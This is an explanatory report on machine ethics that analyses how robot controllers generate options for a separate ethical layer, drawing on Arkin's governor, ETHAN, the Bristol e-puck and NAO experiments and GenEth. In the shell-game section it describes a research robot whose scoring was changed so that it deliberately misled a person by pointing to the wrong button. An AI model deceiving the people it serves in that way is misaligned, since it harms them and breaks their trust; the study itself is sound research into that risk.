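# Hidden ethical reasoning in the part of a robot that proposes its actions

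## Robots whose actions pass an ethical check

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make robots and software take ethics into account when they choose what to do. In several of the field's best-known robot designs, an ordinary controller proposes possible next actions, and a separate module, the ethical layer, checks them against ethical rules before the robot moves. Because the rules are in the ethical layer, people naturally look there for the robot's ethics.

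Dennis and Fisher, two computer scientists at the University of Liverpool, surveyed systems of this sort in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018). They noted that one system's controller proposed only a handful of actions, and that it must already have been using ethical considerations "implicitly" to pick them. They mention this only in part of one sentence. Its importance depends on what an ethical layer can do with the proposals it receives.

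Authors call these proposals behavioural alternatives, tasks or plans; this report uses "options" for all of them. The generator is the part of the robot that produces the options, and the option set is all the options it proposes at one moment.

### Three levels of control and a fourth

Robot controllers vary, but roboticists often describe them as having three levels, which differ in how abstract their output is and how far ahead they plan. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues illustrate this in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* with a robot that fetches a beer. The top level sets the goal of getting the beer from the fridge. The middle level breaks the goal into tasks, such as moving to the fridge and opening its door. The bottom level turns each task into motor actions, such as moving forward or raising an arm. The scheme doesn't require any level to take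 account of people in the kitchen, beyond any collision avoidance the engineers have included.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed a fourth layer that evaluates the output of the other three against ethical criteria. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, want it to check goals, tasks and motor actions. Bremner and colleagues place it between the tasks and the motor actions because their ethical rules fit that level best. The option it evaluates can therefore be a whole errand in one design and a place to walk to in another.

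Arkin's own version, the ethical governor, was for autonomous weapons, and Dennis and Fisher report that the field generally credits it as the first implementation of ethical machine reasoning. The governor intercepts commands from the robot's planning system and lets the harmless ones through. When a command involves lethal force, the governor gathers evidence about the situation, puts it into logical form and tests it against prohibitions and obligations drawn from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. It vetoes the action if the action breaks any prohibition or if no active obligation requires the robot to fire.

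If the action passes the check, the governor also searches for a combination of weapon, targeting pattern and release position that is likely to neutralise the target with the least collateral damage. All of this assumes that the robot can tell who is a combatant. Arkin's group stated that assumption, and their case studies supplied the information in advance, so the demonstrations tested the rule-checking but not perception.

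Arkin's full architecture had other components besides the governor, some of which acted on how the robot produced its behaviour. When an interviewer for Robohub asked whether the approach could also regulate service robots such as personal carers, Arkin said he believed so, since he had meant it to be general.

### Filtering, ranking and the option set

The evaluator, the part of an ethical layer that judges options, can work as a filter or a ranker. A filter passes or rejects each option on its own, as the governor does with a proposed strike. A ranker compares the options and returns the best. Dennis and Fisher cover both when they write that most existing systems "veto or order" what the underlying system suggests.

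Filters and rankers behave differently when every option is bad. A filter may reject them all, so its designer must decide in advance what happens next. Arkin's governor suppresses the lethal act and notifies the planning system so that it can replan. A ranker still puts one of the options first. Dennis and several colleagues built a ranker called ETHAN for unmanned aircraft in exceptional circumstances. A planner gives ETHAN a list of plans, each labelled with the ethical principles it would violate, and ETHAN ranks them by a fixed policy. It can return a plan that breaks the Rules of the Air if the policy ranks every other plan as worse.

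Ranking also permits trade-offs that a strict filter rules out. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) discusses a case in which a person is walking towards a hole, and a robot that normally avoids collisions may do better to bump into the person. A filter that forbids all collisions would block the rescue.

A little notation, which these designers do not themselves use, makes the common limitation easy to see. Let *s* be the situation the robot is in and *G(s)* the option set that the generator yields in that situation. A filter returns some subset of *G(s)*, possibly an empty one. A ranker gives each option *a* a place on some scale of ethical merit, *v(a, s)*, and picks the member of *G(s)* for which *v* is highest. Now let *A(s)* be everything the robot could physically do in *s*. Since *G(s)* is part of *A(s)*,

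max of *v(a, s)* over *G(s)* ≤ max of *v(a, s)* over *A(s)*.

The robot's choice can be no better than the best member of *G(s)*. As Bremner and colleagues write, a layer that acts only as a moderator can evaluate only what the normal controller proposes.

Suppose the beer-fetching robot is crossing the kitchen while a toddler heads for an open staircase. The generator proposes three options: pass the table on the left, pass it on the right, or wait. The toddler falls in all three cases. A perfect evaluator will rate the options as equally bad for the toddler and choose between them on a less important ground, such as the time it takes to reach the fridge. Better ethical rules would not prevent the fall. If the generator also proposed standing at the top of the stairs, the robot could prevent it without any change to the rules in the ethical layer.

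A larger option set is not always an improvement. The inequality compares the best choices open to a perfect evaluator, whereas a real one works from predictions and may overrate an added option that is harmful. In that case the robot was safer with the shorter list. Bremner and colleagues also expect that evaluating a large number of options will be impractical in most settings. Somebody therefore has to keep *G(s)* small, which raises the question of how they decide what to include.

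### Why designers keep the layer separate

Vanderelst and Winfield grant that a designer could spread a robot's ethical reasoning through the existing levels of its controller instead of putting it in a separate layer. They think humans probably work this way, using the same mental processes for ethical decisions as for any others. They keep the layer separate for engineering reasons, which they credit to Arkin.

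The ethical layer stands directly before execution, so it acts as a fail-safe. A harmful option still has to get past it, whatever has gone wrong earlier. Engineers can also inspect the layer, and prove things about it, without having to do the same for the whole robot. Bremner and colleagues call this a key advantage. The core of their system's ethical decision module is two rules and the comparisons those rules rely on, which leaves far less to inspect than a controller that includes path planning, sensing and motor control.

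These are good reasons, but both concern the evaluator. A final check can stop a harmful option but can't add an option that is missing. A proof about the layer shows how it will treat the members of *G(s)*, but not how they got there.

### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

Whether anything the generator in such a robot does counts as "ethical" depends partly on how the word is defined, and most of the terms come from the philosopher James Moor. His 2006 paper, *The Nature, Importance and Difficulty of Machine Ethics*, sorted machines into ethical-impact agents, implicit ethical agents, explicit ethical agents and full ethical agents. Moor explained the scheme for general readers in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). An ethical-impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, and even a digital watch can qualify if it helps its owner get to appointments on time.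 A full ethical agent has consciousness, intentionality and free will; normal adult humans are his main example.

The designs with ethical layers fall between those extremes. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. Moor's examples are devices that warn pilots when they fly too near the ground and cash machines, which check the customer's funds and must pay out the right sum. A cash machine can do this without any representation of honesty. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor describes the explicit agent as acting from ethics, while the implicit one only acts according to ethics.

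Alan Winfield's laboratory in Bristol built the robot that prompted Dennis and Fisher's remark. He applied the scheme to his own work in *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (Robohub, 2015). He classed the blunt plastic knife from an airline meal as implicit, along with a robot that stops when somebody walks in front of it. He argued that one of his earlier robots is explicit because it simulates the consequences of its possible next actions and then chooses between them by ethical rules.

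Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, observe that designers typically make an implicit agent by removing unethical actions from the options it can choose from, and they class an unmanned vehicle with Arkin's governor as implicit. Dennis and Fisher include the same governor in a survey restricted to explicit systems, because they count a system as explicit if it reasons about ethical concepts. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues object that such machines are too opaque for a test of that kind. They propose that an outside observer class a machine as explicit if an ethical theory predicts its behaviour better than any rival theory and nobody can guarantee that it will always comply. On this view, a proof that a robot obeys its rules is evidence that it is only implicitly ethical.

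Moor's criterion seems more useful for a robot in two parts, because the puzzle is about what each part contains. It has to apply to each part separately, which goes a step beyond Moor. He writes about whole machines, though he allows that one machine can be of more than one kind. The evaluator may then reason explicitly about ethics, using rules or values that the system represents and people can inspect. The generator may embody an implicit ethical consideration, a value that shapes what the system does without being represented in it as a value. Dennis and Fisher in effect say that one actual robot was like this.

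### Writing the rules so that people can check them

Designers who want ethical reasoning that people can read sometimes write it as a BDI agent, a program that chooses actions by explicit rules over its beliefs, desires and intentions. In this approach, which goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman, beliefs are the program's information about its surroundings, which may be wrong, desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. The program repeatedly updates its beliefs from the sensors, finds a rule whose condition its beliefs and goals satisfy, and carries out that rule, which may move the robot or change the program's beliefs. In the ethical layer of Bremner and colleagues, for example, the belief that a person is close to danger determines which of the two rules for comparing tasks applies. Because the program chooses a rule by logical deduction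 from stated beliefs, a person can later trace why it acted as it did. Bremner and colleagues think such an account is often hard to extract from a numerical utility function and virtually impossible to extract from a neural network.

Programs of this kind are also suited to model checking, an exhaustive automatic search through a model's possible runs. Engineers write a model *M* of every way the program could run, and a property φ in formal logic. The checker then establishes whether φ holds in all of those runs (*M* ⊨ φ), whereas ordinary testing samples only some of them. The search space has to be finite and preferably small. Arbitrary numerical scores tend to make it infinite or very large, which is one reason Bremner and colleagues replaced an earlier design's scoring function with logical rules for comparing options.

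Model checking of ETHAN established, among other things, that the agent selected a plan that violated some principle only because all the other available plans, meaning those in *G(s)*, were worse. Bremner and colleagues caution that in an unpredictable world nobody can show that an agent always does the right thing, only that it acts for the right reasons, given what it believes. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, fairly objects that the method assumes designers have foreseen the context in which the agent operates. Nallur also objects that the method assumes only one plan could apply, but this is hard to reconcile with ETHAN, which was designed to rank several plans.

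### Asimov's laws as a test code

An evaluator needs a code of ethics to apply, but there is no agreed code, so experimenters have often used the three laws that Isaac Asimov gave the robots in his science fiction. Under the first law, a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first. The third requires it to protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two.

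Hardly anyone in the field recommends Asimov's laws for real use. Bremner and colleagues note that the laws give no guidance when two people are in danger and the robot can save only one. Moor points out that a robot that strictly followed the First Law might have to roam the world preventing harm, or interfere with its owner's plans whenever they involved some risk. Vanderelst and Winfield use the laws anyway, as do Bremner and colleagues, who call them a "test code of ethics". The laws are familiar, simple and already about robots, whereas a general theory such as utilitarianism would need adapting. Both groups say they give the laws no special standing. A successful trial therefore shows that the machinery can apply a code, but is no evidence that the code is good.

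The clause about inaction is the part of the laws that is useful for studying option sets. Bremner and colleagues take it as a sign that ethical reasoning cannot consist only of reacting to proposals. A layer that can only veto options can enforce the ban on injuring people by rejecting any option that would injure someone, but it can enforce the ban on standing by only if *G(s)* already includes a rescue.

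## The Bristol robots: from every possible move to five chosen ones

At the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, Winfield and his colleagues built two robots that could perform this kind of rescue. Both applied rules modelled on Asimov's, but the earlier robot considered about thirty places to move to, and the later one at most five.

The example of the person walking towards a hole comes from the thought experiment that began this work. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, give the robot four possible next moves. A simulator in the robot's control system, which they call a consequence engine, predicts how each move will turn out for the robot and the person. Each outcome gets a danger score from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), with 4 for a low-speed collision.

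| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to person | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe and the person falls into the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot collides with the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe and the person falls into the hole |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the move with the least dangerous outcome for the person. Here that is "ahead right", so the robot bumps into the person and both receive a 4. In a later retelling, Winfield (2025) says the "collision" was simple obstacle avoidance and the two never touched.

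Without the third row, the person scores 10 in every case. The same rule treats these cases as "equally safe", so the robot goes back to looking after itself.

### Thirty moves on a grid

The illustration needed only four hand-picked moves. For the trials, Winfield and colleagues used small wheeled robots called e-pucks in a 220 cm by 180 cm arena with a virtual hole 60 cm square. One e-puck had the consequence engine. Another stood in for the person and could avoid obstacles but could not sense the hole.

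Computing time limited how many moves the robot could consider. The consequence engine began a new cycle every half second, and its simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate about 300 seconds of movement per cycle. That was enough to simulate about 30 moves for ten seconds each. A grid over the whole arena would have needed more moves than that, so the team laid a grid of 6 by 5 points over a square metre around the hole and the robot's goal. Each point was a place the robot could go to, and a few were inside the hole.

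This robot's controller suggested all possible alternatives, as Dennis and Fisher say, but only within a grid that covered about a quarter of the arena. The grid's position put the robot's options near the danger, where any rescue would have to happen, although Winfield and colleagues present the choice purely as a way to save computing time.

However, the robot had the same grid of possible moves in every trial, even when it was alone. The person affected only how the robot scored the points on the grid. One part of the score drew the robot towards its goal. A stronger part, which applied only when the simulation predicted danger to another robot, favoured points that would bring the rescuer closer to the robot in danger. The ethical reasoning therefore took place in the evaluator, while the generator was close to neutral.

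The team ran three sets of trials. In the first, the robot was alone, and steering only toward its goal would have taken it straight through the hole, but it went round every time. In the second, the stand-in headed directly for the hole. The robot left its route, came close enough to set off the stand-in's obstacle avoidance, and then carried on to its goal. This worked in every run, though the paper doesn't give the number of runs.

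The third set had two stand-ins, both heading for the hole from the same distance. The robot saved at least one of them in about 58% of 33 runs, including 9% in which it saved both. It saved neither in the rest. In the run that the paper illustrates, it tried to rescue both at once and missed both. The successes came from small random differences in starting time or position, which sometimes led the robot to detect danger to one stand-in first.

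In their workshop slides *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015) call the behaviour "dithering" and trace it to the robot's lack of memory, since it decided from scratch in each cycle. They thought sticking to the first decision would be just as bad. In the 2014 paper they had already declined to add a tie-breaking rule because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds.

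These failures came from the evaluator, not from a lack of options. The grid contained moves that could save either stand-in, as the luckier runs showed, but the robot failed to settle on one of them. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* later presented a rewritten version of the system, with a formal check of the evaluator.

### Five places to walk to

Winfield (2015), in *Towards ethical robots*, reports that the laboratory then switched to NAOs, humanoid robots better suited to research on how people and robots interact. His colleague Dieter Vanderelst rebuilt the architecture from scratch.

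The new version had no grid. Vanderelst and Winfield cite a study of human reasoning in which the best-fitting model assumed that people weigh no more than two or three strategies at a time. They infer that a robot should also need only a few options, and add that a short list keeps it responsive. This is a reason to have few options, but not a way to choose them. Some of thirty points spread around a hole will probably lie in a person's way, but if the robot considers only five, somebody has to put one there on purpose.

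The arena measured 3 m by 2.5 m and contained two NAO robots, one with the ethical layer and the other playing the person. Two small tables marked locations A and B, and the experimenters could label either one dangerous. The person walked at up to about 0.03 metres per second and the robot at up to about 0.08, which made it easier for the robot to intercept the person. Each machine stopped automatically if it came within half a metre of the other, so the robot could halt the person by getting in the way.

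The robot controller produced the options as follows, and the ethical layer checked them about once a second:

1. The controller compared the direction of the person's gaze with the directions of A and B, and took the closer match as the person's goal. The NAO playing the person always turned its head towards its goal, which made the guess an easy one.
2. It assumed that the person would walk to that goal in a straight line.
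3. It proposed five places for the robot to go: A, B and three evenly spaced intercept points, places on the person's predicted path where the robot could stand to stop them reaching danger.
4. It dropped any place that the robot could not reach before the person did.
5. If the person was moving at less than 0.005 metres per second, it proposed only A and B.

When the person stood still, *G(s)* was {A, B}. When the person walked, it was {A, B, *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃} minus whatever was out of reach. The controller added the intercept points for any walking person, whether or not the place ahead was dangerous. The ethical layer accounted for danger later, when it simulated the options and scored them.

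### Scoring the five places

For each option, the ethical layer simulated the robot walking straight to the proposed place and the person walking straight to the inferred goal. If the simulated paths brought them within half a metre of each other, both stopped there. The layer then took the final distance *d*, in metres, between each of them and the dangerous location, and turned it into a safety level:

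*I(d)* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25))).

This gives about 0.08 at the dangerous spot, 0.5 at 25 cm away and 0.92 at 50 cm. Vanderelst and Winfield chose the constants 10 and 0.25 arbitrarily and report that other values gave similar results.

Write *h* for the person's safety level under an option and *e* for the robot's own. Let *o* be 1 if the option obeys an order from the person, −1 if it disregards one and 0 if there is no order. The desirability *D* of the option is then

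*D* = *e* + 0.75 × *o*, if *h* > 0.75;

*D* = *h*, if *h* ≤ 0.75.

The person counted as safe when more than about 36 cm from the danger. If an option kept the person safe, its score depended on obedience and the robot's own safety, with obedience weighing more. If an option would leave the person in danger, those two factors didn't count. The layer enforced the highest-scoring option if it beat the next best by at least 0.2, a margin meant to stop noise from making the robot switch back and forth.

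### The four experiments

Vanderelst and Winfield designed four experiments to show that the robot respected the priorities among Asimov's laws. They used the same code throughout and changed only the starting goals, the orders and which location was dangerous.

In experiments 1 and 2 the person stood still, so the controller proposed only A and B. B was dangerous, and it was the robot's initial goal. When the person gave no order, the layer redirected the robot to A, as the third law requires. By the formula, A scores almost 1 and B scores 0.08. When the person ordered the robot to go to B, it went there despite the danger, as the second law requires. The order raises B's score to 0.83 and lowers A's to about 0.25.

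In experiments 3 and 4 the person walked towards A, now the dangerous location, while the robot's goal was B. In experiment 3 the robot turned aside, blocked the person's path, and went on to B once the person had stopped. It came closer to the danger than the person did. At the moment the paper illustrates, the controller had dropped one intercept point because the robot couldn't get there in time, so the layer was choosing among four options. Experiment 4 was the same except that the person first ordered the robot to go to B. The robot disobeyed until it had stopped the person, then carried out the order.

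The paper presents these results as plotted paths, including five for experiment 1, and gives no success rates. The paths show that the mechanism can work in a simple arena with one person and two possible destinations, but they provide little evidence of how often it would work elsewhere.

Experiments 1 and 2 didn't involve the intercept points, but Experiment 3 probably depended on them. Without them, the controller would have proposed only A and B. If the robot continued to B, the person would reach A, and the option would score 0.08. If the robot instead hurried to A and blocked the person, the person would be safe, so the score would depend on the robot's safety. But the robot would be standing on the dangerous spot, so this option would also score 0.08. With the scores tied, the layer would not change the robot's goal, and the person would walk into danger. An intercept point further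 back along the path breaks the tie, because the robot and the person both end up at a safe distance and the score is close to 1. This is a prediction from the published formula, as Vanderelst and Winfield did not run such a trial.

The same arithmetic does not fully explain the result of experiment 4. Stopping the person there means disregarding an order, so the rescue scores at most 0.25, while obeying and letting the person walk on scores 0.08. (These scores assume that the 0.75 multiplies the order term, which fits the result. If the rule subtracted 0.75 instead, the rescue would score below zero and the robot would have obeyed.) The rescue scores higher, but by less than the required 0.2. The robot made the rescue anyway, so the code may have applied the margin differently from how the paper describes it. Vanderelst and Winfield published their code and data, so someone could check.

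### What Dennis and Fisher noticed

This controller prompted Dennis and Fisher's remark. They conclude that, because it generated the options itself, it was "clearly implicitly using ethical considerations in order to generate options for the ethical layer".

The remark comes in a passage on proactivity, a system's ability to start a new action for ethical reasons. The next sentence discusses work at Bristol on an ethical layer that would request more options when the controller's were not good enough. Bremner and colleagues later built this idea into a robot.

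Dennis and Fisher don't identify the ethical considerations or explain what makes their use implicit, but the published procedure suggests what the considerations were. It selects points on another person's path, where a robot trying to reach A or B would ordinarily have no reason to go. It also tests whether the robot can reach such a point before the person passes, which matters only for getting in the person's way. Both steps make sense if the designers had already decided that the robot should be able to stop people, and are hard to explain otherwise.

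### The generation module in the preprint

An earlier preprint on the NAO robot, *An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016), drew the boundary between controller and ethical layer differently, placing a generation module inside the ethical layer. The ordinary controller still submitted its own proposals, and the module could add others that the controller might never produce. The preprint gives the example of robots in a factory hall, which should always consider stopping a person who approaches dangerous equipment. A generation module could guarantee that this option was among the proposals.

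The preprint's diagram also had a feedback loop. If the evaluator found none of the options satisfactory, it could trigger the generation module to produce more, and the predicted harm could guide the search. For example, if a robot predicted that opening the door to room 221 would hit somebody, the module could propose warning the person first. Vanderelst and Winfield expected the loop to matter most for robots with so many possible actions that no module could list them all.

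The version they built was simpler. Its generation module produced A, B and three points along the person's predicted path, and they don't describe using the loop in the experiments. The layer also inferred the person's goal from gaze, which the controller does in the journal version.

The diagram in the journal version no longer includes the generation module or the feedback loop. The ethical layer consists of a simulation module and an evaluation module, and it receives the set of options from the robot controller. Under the heading "The Ethical Layer", Vanderelst and Winfield write that the controller "was assumed to generate" the options, but a few lines later they still refer to "the generation module". They do not explain why they moved option generation from the ethical layer to the controller.

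The procedure itself changed much less, as this comparison shows:

| | 2016 preprint | Journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Producer of the options | Generation module in the ethical layer | Robot controller |
| Options for a walking person | A, B and three points on the path | The same |
| Places the robot cannot reach first | No rule for dropping them | Dropped |
| Speed below which the person counts as still | 0.05 m/s | 0.005 m/s |
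| Score when the person is safe | *e* + *h* without an order, *h* with one | *e* + 0.75 × *o* |
| Score when the person is in danger | *h* | *h* |
| Margin of 0.2 | Between the best and worst options | Between the best and next best |

The preprint's speed threshold of 0.05 metres per second is probably a misprint. The person's top speed in the four experiments was about 0.03 metres per second, so with that threshold the robot would always have classed the person as still and never considered an intercept point.

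The change in scoring also affects how much the generator has to supply. Under the preprint's rule, a robot that blocks the person by standing on the dangerous spot scores about 1, because the person's safety counts towards the total. The robot could therefore have made the rescue in experiment 3 with going to A as its only option. Under the journal version's rule, going to A only ties with doing nothing, so the rescue depends more heavily on the intercept points.

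The preprint also reports a test that the journal version leaves out. Two people walked towards A and B, both of which were dangerous. The robot went to the slower walker, which its designers had not foreseen. A sensible rescuer would stop whoever was closer to danger and then try to stop the other. Vanderelst and Winfield explain that the layer maximised the outcome of a single action. The option set also contributed, because each option was a single place to walk to, so none represented stopping one person and then the other.

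Dennis and Fisher's remark fits only the journal version of the design. They date the NAO work to 2016, the year of the preprint, but describe the options as coming from the underlying control system. In the preprint, a module of the ethical layer produces the same intercept points, and a reader would expect to find ethical considerations in that layer.

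## When producing options counts as ethical reasoning

The following is a reconstruction, from the published design, of the argument behind Dennis and Fisher's remark about the NAO robot's controller:

1. The option set contained intercept points when a person was walking.
2. Those points served none of the goals that anyone had assigned to the robot.
3. They were in the set because a person might need protecting.
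4. Choosing options for that reason means using an ethical consideration.
5. So the generator used an ethical consideration.

Dennis and Fisher wrote only that the control system used ethical considerations implicitly, which is a weaker claim than saying the generator reasoned about ethics.

### What the intercept points were for

The published procedure supports steps 1 and 2. The robot always started with B as its goal, and its speech recognition could recognize only two orders, "Go to location A" and "Go to location B", so nobody could have sent it to an intercept point. The intercept points weren't useful as stops on the way either, because the robot planned a straight path to its destination.

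But an option that serves no assigned goal is not necessarily ethical. In experiment 1, for example, nobody had assigned A as a goal, but the layer sent the robot there to protect the robot itself. The argument therefore also needs the claim that the intercept points were among the options for a person's sake.

Bremner and colleagues say they chose their robot's method of proposing actions because it was likely to produce interceptions that would keep the person from reaching danger. Vanderelst and Winfield, who used a similar method earlier, come close to saying the same when they explain that the robot in experiment 3 could stop the person only by intercepting them. Winfield co-wrote both papers, so the later explanation probably applies to the earlier design too.

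The option set alone could not have settled the question, because a robot can stand at the same intercept point to keep someone away from a hole or away from a fire exit. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) illustrates the problem with a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. Two buttons on the arena floor replaced the cups. Of the two NAO robots, one had information about which button was correct, and the other played the person, who did not. About once a second, the informed robot evaluated five options: do nothing, walk to the left button, walk to the right button, point at the left button or point at the right button. It assumed that the person would go wherever it pointed.

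Let *q*ₕ be the person's predicted result and *q*ₑ the robot's own, each calculated from the final distance to the wrong button. Vanderelst and Winfield changed the one line of code that turned these into a score:

- With *q* = *q*ₕ the robot was helpful. It pointed out the correct button when the person headed for the wrong one, and otherwise did not interfere.
- With *q* = *q*ₑ it was competitive, and went to the correct button itself whatever the person did.
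- With *q* = −*q*ₕ it was aggressive. It pointed to the wrong button when the person headed for the correct one, and otherwise did nothing.

The helpful robot and the aggressive robot both relied on pointing, while the competitive robot didn't need it. Including pointing among the options therefore suggests that the designers expected the robot to care how the person fared, but it doesn't show whether the robot would want the person to win or lose. Intercept points are ambiguous in the same way, so only evidence about the designers can show that the points were there to protect people. That evidence is fairly good for the Bristol robots.

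### Whether every design choice would count

Dennis and Fisher concede that one can view any machine reasoning as ethical at some level of abstraction, which opens their remark about the NAO robot to an objection. An engineer who sets a robot's top speed or buys a cheaper sensor makes a choice that could affect somebody's safety. If such a choice is enough to make reasoning ethical, every generator uses ethical considerations, and the remark is true but trivial. Restricting their survey to explicit systems doesn't answer the objection, because the remark is about a part of the robot that does no explicit ethical reasoning.

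The best reply is that design choices differ in how much of their explanation is ethical. A low top speed protects people, but it also saves battery power and makes the robot less likely to fall, so an engineer might choose it without thinking of people. The robot's errands don't explain why it should consider intercept points, which would put it in somebody's path. Only the aim of protecting people explains that. The difference is one of degree, and some cases will be borderline, but the intercept points are not.

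They also involve the person's safety, the value that the ethical layer's formula puts first. Concern for safety had already determined up to three of the five options that the formula would score. Someone who read only the formula to find out how the robot protected people would learn how it recognised a good rescue, but not why it had any rescues to consider. The choice of a sensor doesn't usually mislead an inspector in this way.

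The objection refutes the broad claim that a generator is ethically interesting whenever values have influenced it. It does not refute the narrower claim that this generator embodied the value the layer existed to apply, and that the robot's rescues probably depended on it.

### Whether the designers did the reasoning

Another objection is that any ethical reasoning was done by the designers, not the machine. The designers chose the intercept points because they wanted the robot to protect people. The controller merely carried out the procedure, and would have proposed the same points for a person on the way to a safe table. Vanderelst and Winfield write in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* that robots are simply tools, and that humans must always be responsible for their good behaviour. Even if they are right about responsibility, that leaves open whether the controller itself was reasoning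 ethically.

Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh illustrate implicit ethics with somebody in prison, whose actions are "constrained to good". The people who built the prison thought about theft, but a prisoner with nothing to steal doesn't have to. The NAO's generator seems to be in the prisoner's position, except that its designers added good options, whereas a prison removes bad ones.

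The objection applies equally to the ethical layer. The designers also wrote the layer's scoring formula, chose the weight for obedience and decided how far from danger a person had to be to count as safe. If a machine can't use a consideration that its designers supplied, then the ethical layer didn't use one either, and none of the robots in Dennis and Fisher's survey is explicitly ethical. Bremner and colleagues say in a footnote that such a robot doesn't have to be a full moral agent and that its reasoning only has to take ethical considerations into account.

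However, the layer and the generator took them into account differently. The layer's scores depended on a prediction of danger to the person, whereas the generator's calculations were purely geometric, and none of its variables stood for danger or harm. The designers had already worked out why the controller might need to get in somebody's way, so it only had to calculate how to do it.

Dennis and Fisher's wording is still accurate, because a system can use a consideration implicitly without reasoning about it. But the stronger claim that the generator was doing its own ethical reasoning does not hold.

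### Three tests

Dennis and Fisher give no general way to tell which generators use ethical considerations, but the discussion so far suggests three tests.

Under the purpose test, producing an option counts as ethical reasoning if the designer included that option for an ethical reason. This test fits Dennis and Fisher's remark best, but it is hard to apply because many designers leave no record of their reasons.

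The value-change test checks whether the option set would change if the value changed. One version is an experiment on the finished robot. Let *G*ᵥ(*s*) be the option set the robot produces in situation *s* when it has value *v*. The generator passes if replacing *v* with another value *w* makes *G*ᵥ(*s*) ≠ *G*𝓌(*s*) in at least one situation. The shell-game study in effect ran this experiment. The robot had three different values in turn but the same five options throughout, so its generator fails.

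In the other version of the value-change test, we imagine designers who lacked the value and ask whether they would have built the same generator. For the intercept points, the answer is probably no. This version usually gives the same result as the purpose test, but the two can differ when designers have several reasons for an option and any one of them would have been enough.

In the representation test, an inspector looks for the value in the code that produces the options, for example as a variable for predicted harm. This test is the closest of the three to Moor's idea of explicit ethics, and the inspector can apply it without asking anyone about motives. But a programmer could call any number "harm", so the inspector has to check that the number tracks harm and affects which options the code produces.

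### GenEth and its six actions

The intercept points are an unusual case, and a system with a more ordinary list of options makes a good comparison. Anderson and Anderson, in *GenEth*, describe a program that works out ethical principles through a dialogue with ethicists. It represents each action by a row of whole numbers, one for each duty, which record how far the action satisfies or violates that duty. To compare actions *a* and *b*, it subtracts one row from the other:

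Δᵢ = *d*ᵢ(*a*) − *d*ᵢ(*b*).

The principle is a set of clauses, and each clause *j* gives a minimum *m*ᵢⱼ for every difference Δᵢ. Action *a* is preferable to *b* if, for at least one clause *j*, Δᵢ ≥ *m*ᵢⱼ for every duty *i*. The ethicists judge particular cases, and the program searches for clauses that fit all their judgements.

In a made-up example, a patient has refused some medicine, and the only duties are to prevent harm and to respect autonomy. Notifying a supervisor scores 2 for preventing harm and −1 for autonomy, while reminding the patient again scores 1 for each. The differences are +1 for preventing harm and −2 for autonomy. A clause that requires differences of at least +1 and −2, respectively, makes notifying the supervisor preferable. If the medicine mattered less and notifying scored only 1 for preventing harm, the first difference would fall to 0 and the clause would no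 longer apply.

GenEth's developers later connected it to a simulated NAO robot that looks after an elderly patient. The robot can charge its battery, look for tasks, engage with the patient, remind the patient to take medicine, warn a patient who hasn't taken it or notify an overseer. It uses its sensor data to score these six actions on duties that include minimising harm, respecting autonomy and staying ready for work. It then ranks the actions with the learned principle and carries out the top one. Dennis and Fisher report that the principle divides the possible comparisons into 13 regions.

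The developers also tested GenEth's judgement by giving five ethicists, one of whom worked on the project, 28 multiple-choice questions about dilemmas in four domains. The ethicists agreed with GenEth on 123 of the 140 answers, or about 88%, although 60% of the questions came from cases that the program had learned from. Because the questions were about which of the listed actions was preferable, the results are some evidence that GenEth ranks actions as ethicists would, but not that the robot's list of six actions is a good one. Fetching a glass of water isn't on that list, for example, so the robot can't do it for a patient who needs one, however good its principle is.

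### Applying the tests

The table applies the tests to GenEth's list and to four features of the Bristol robots. The answers are inferences from the published designs, not the designers' own claims. The grid is an idealised version of the e-puck's, with points across the whole floor.

| Feature | Was the designer's reason to protect or help people? | Would editing the value in the finished robot change the options? | Would designers without the value have left the feature out? | Does the code that produces the options represent the value? |
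|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept points | Yes | No | Probably | No |
| Dropping unreachable points | Indirectly | No | Probably | No |
| Ordinary collision avoidance | Partly | No | Probably not | No |
| Full grid of moves | No | No | No | No |
| GenEth's six actions | Mostly | No | In part | No, only the ranking does |

As published, the rule about unreachable points covers every place the controller proposes, including A and B. Read literally, it would remove A from the robot's options if the person was going to get there first, even if the robot had an errand at A and could do it just as well by arriving second. The rule also makes sense only if a robot that arrives late can't help. That was true in the arena, but a robot that can call an ambulance should still go to somebody who has already fallen.

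Collision avoidance is a weaker case of ethical reasoning. Winfield had earlier classed a robot that stops when somebody walks in front of it as implicitly ethical. But the half-metre rule in the NAO experiments also stopped the robots when they came too close to their goal tables, and a designer who wanted only to avoid repair costs might well have written the same rule. The rule also limits how the robot carries out an option without changing the list of options.

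A full grid of places to go comes closest to a neutral generator, but it leaves out other kinds of action, such as pointing or calling out. The shell-game robot could help the person without taking a step because its designers had included gestures. Somebody has to decide which kinds of action the robot will consider before a grid can cover them all, and that decision may be ethical.

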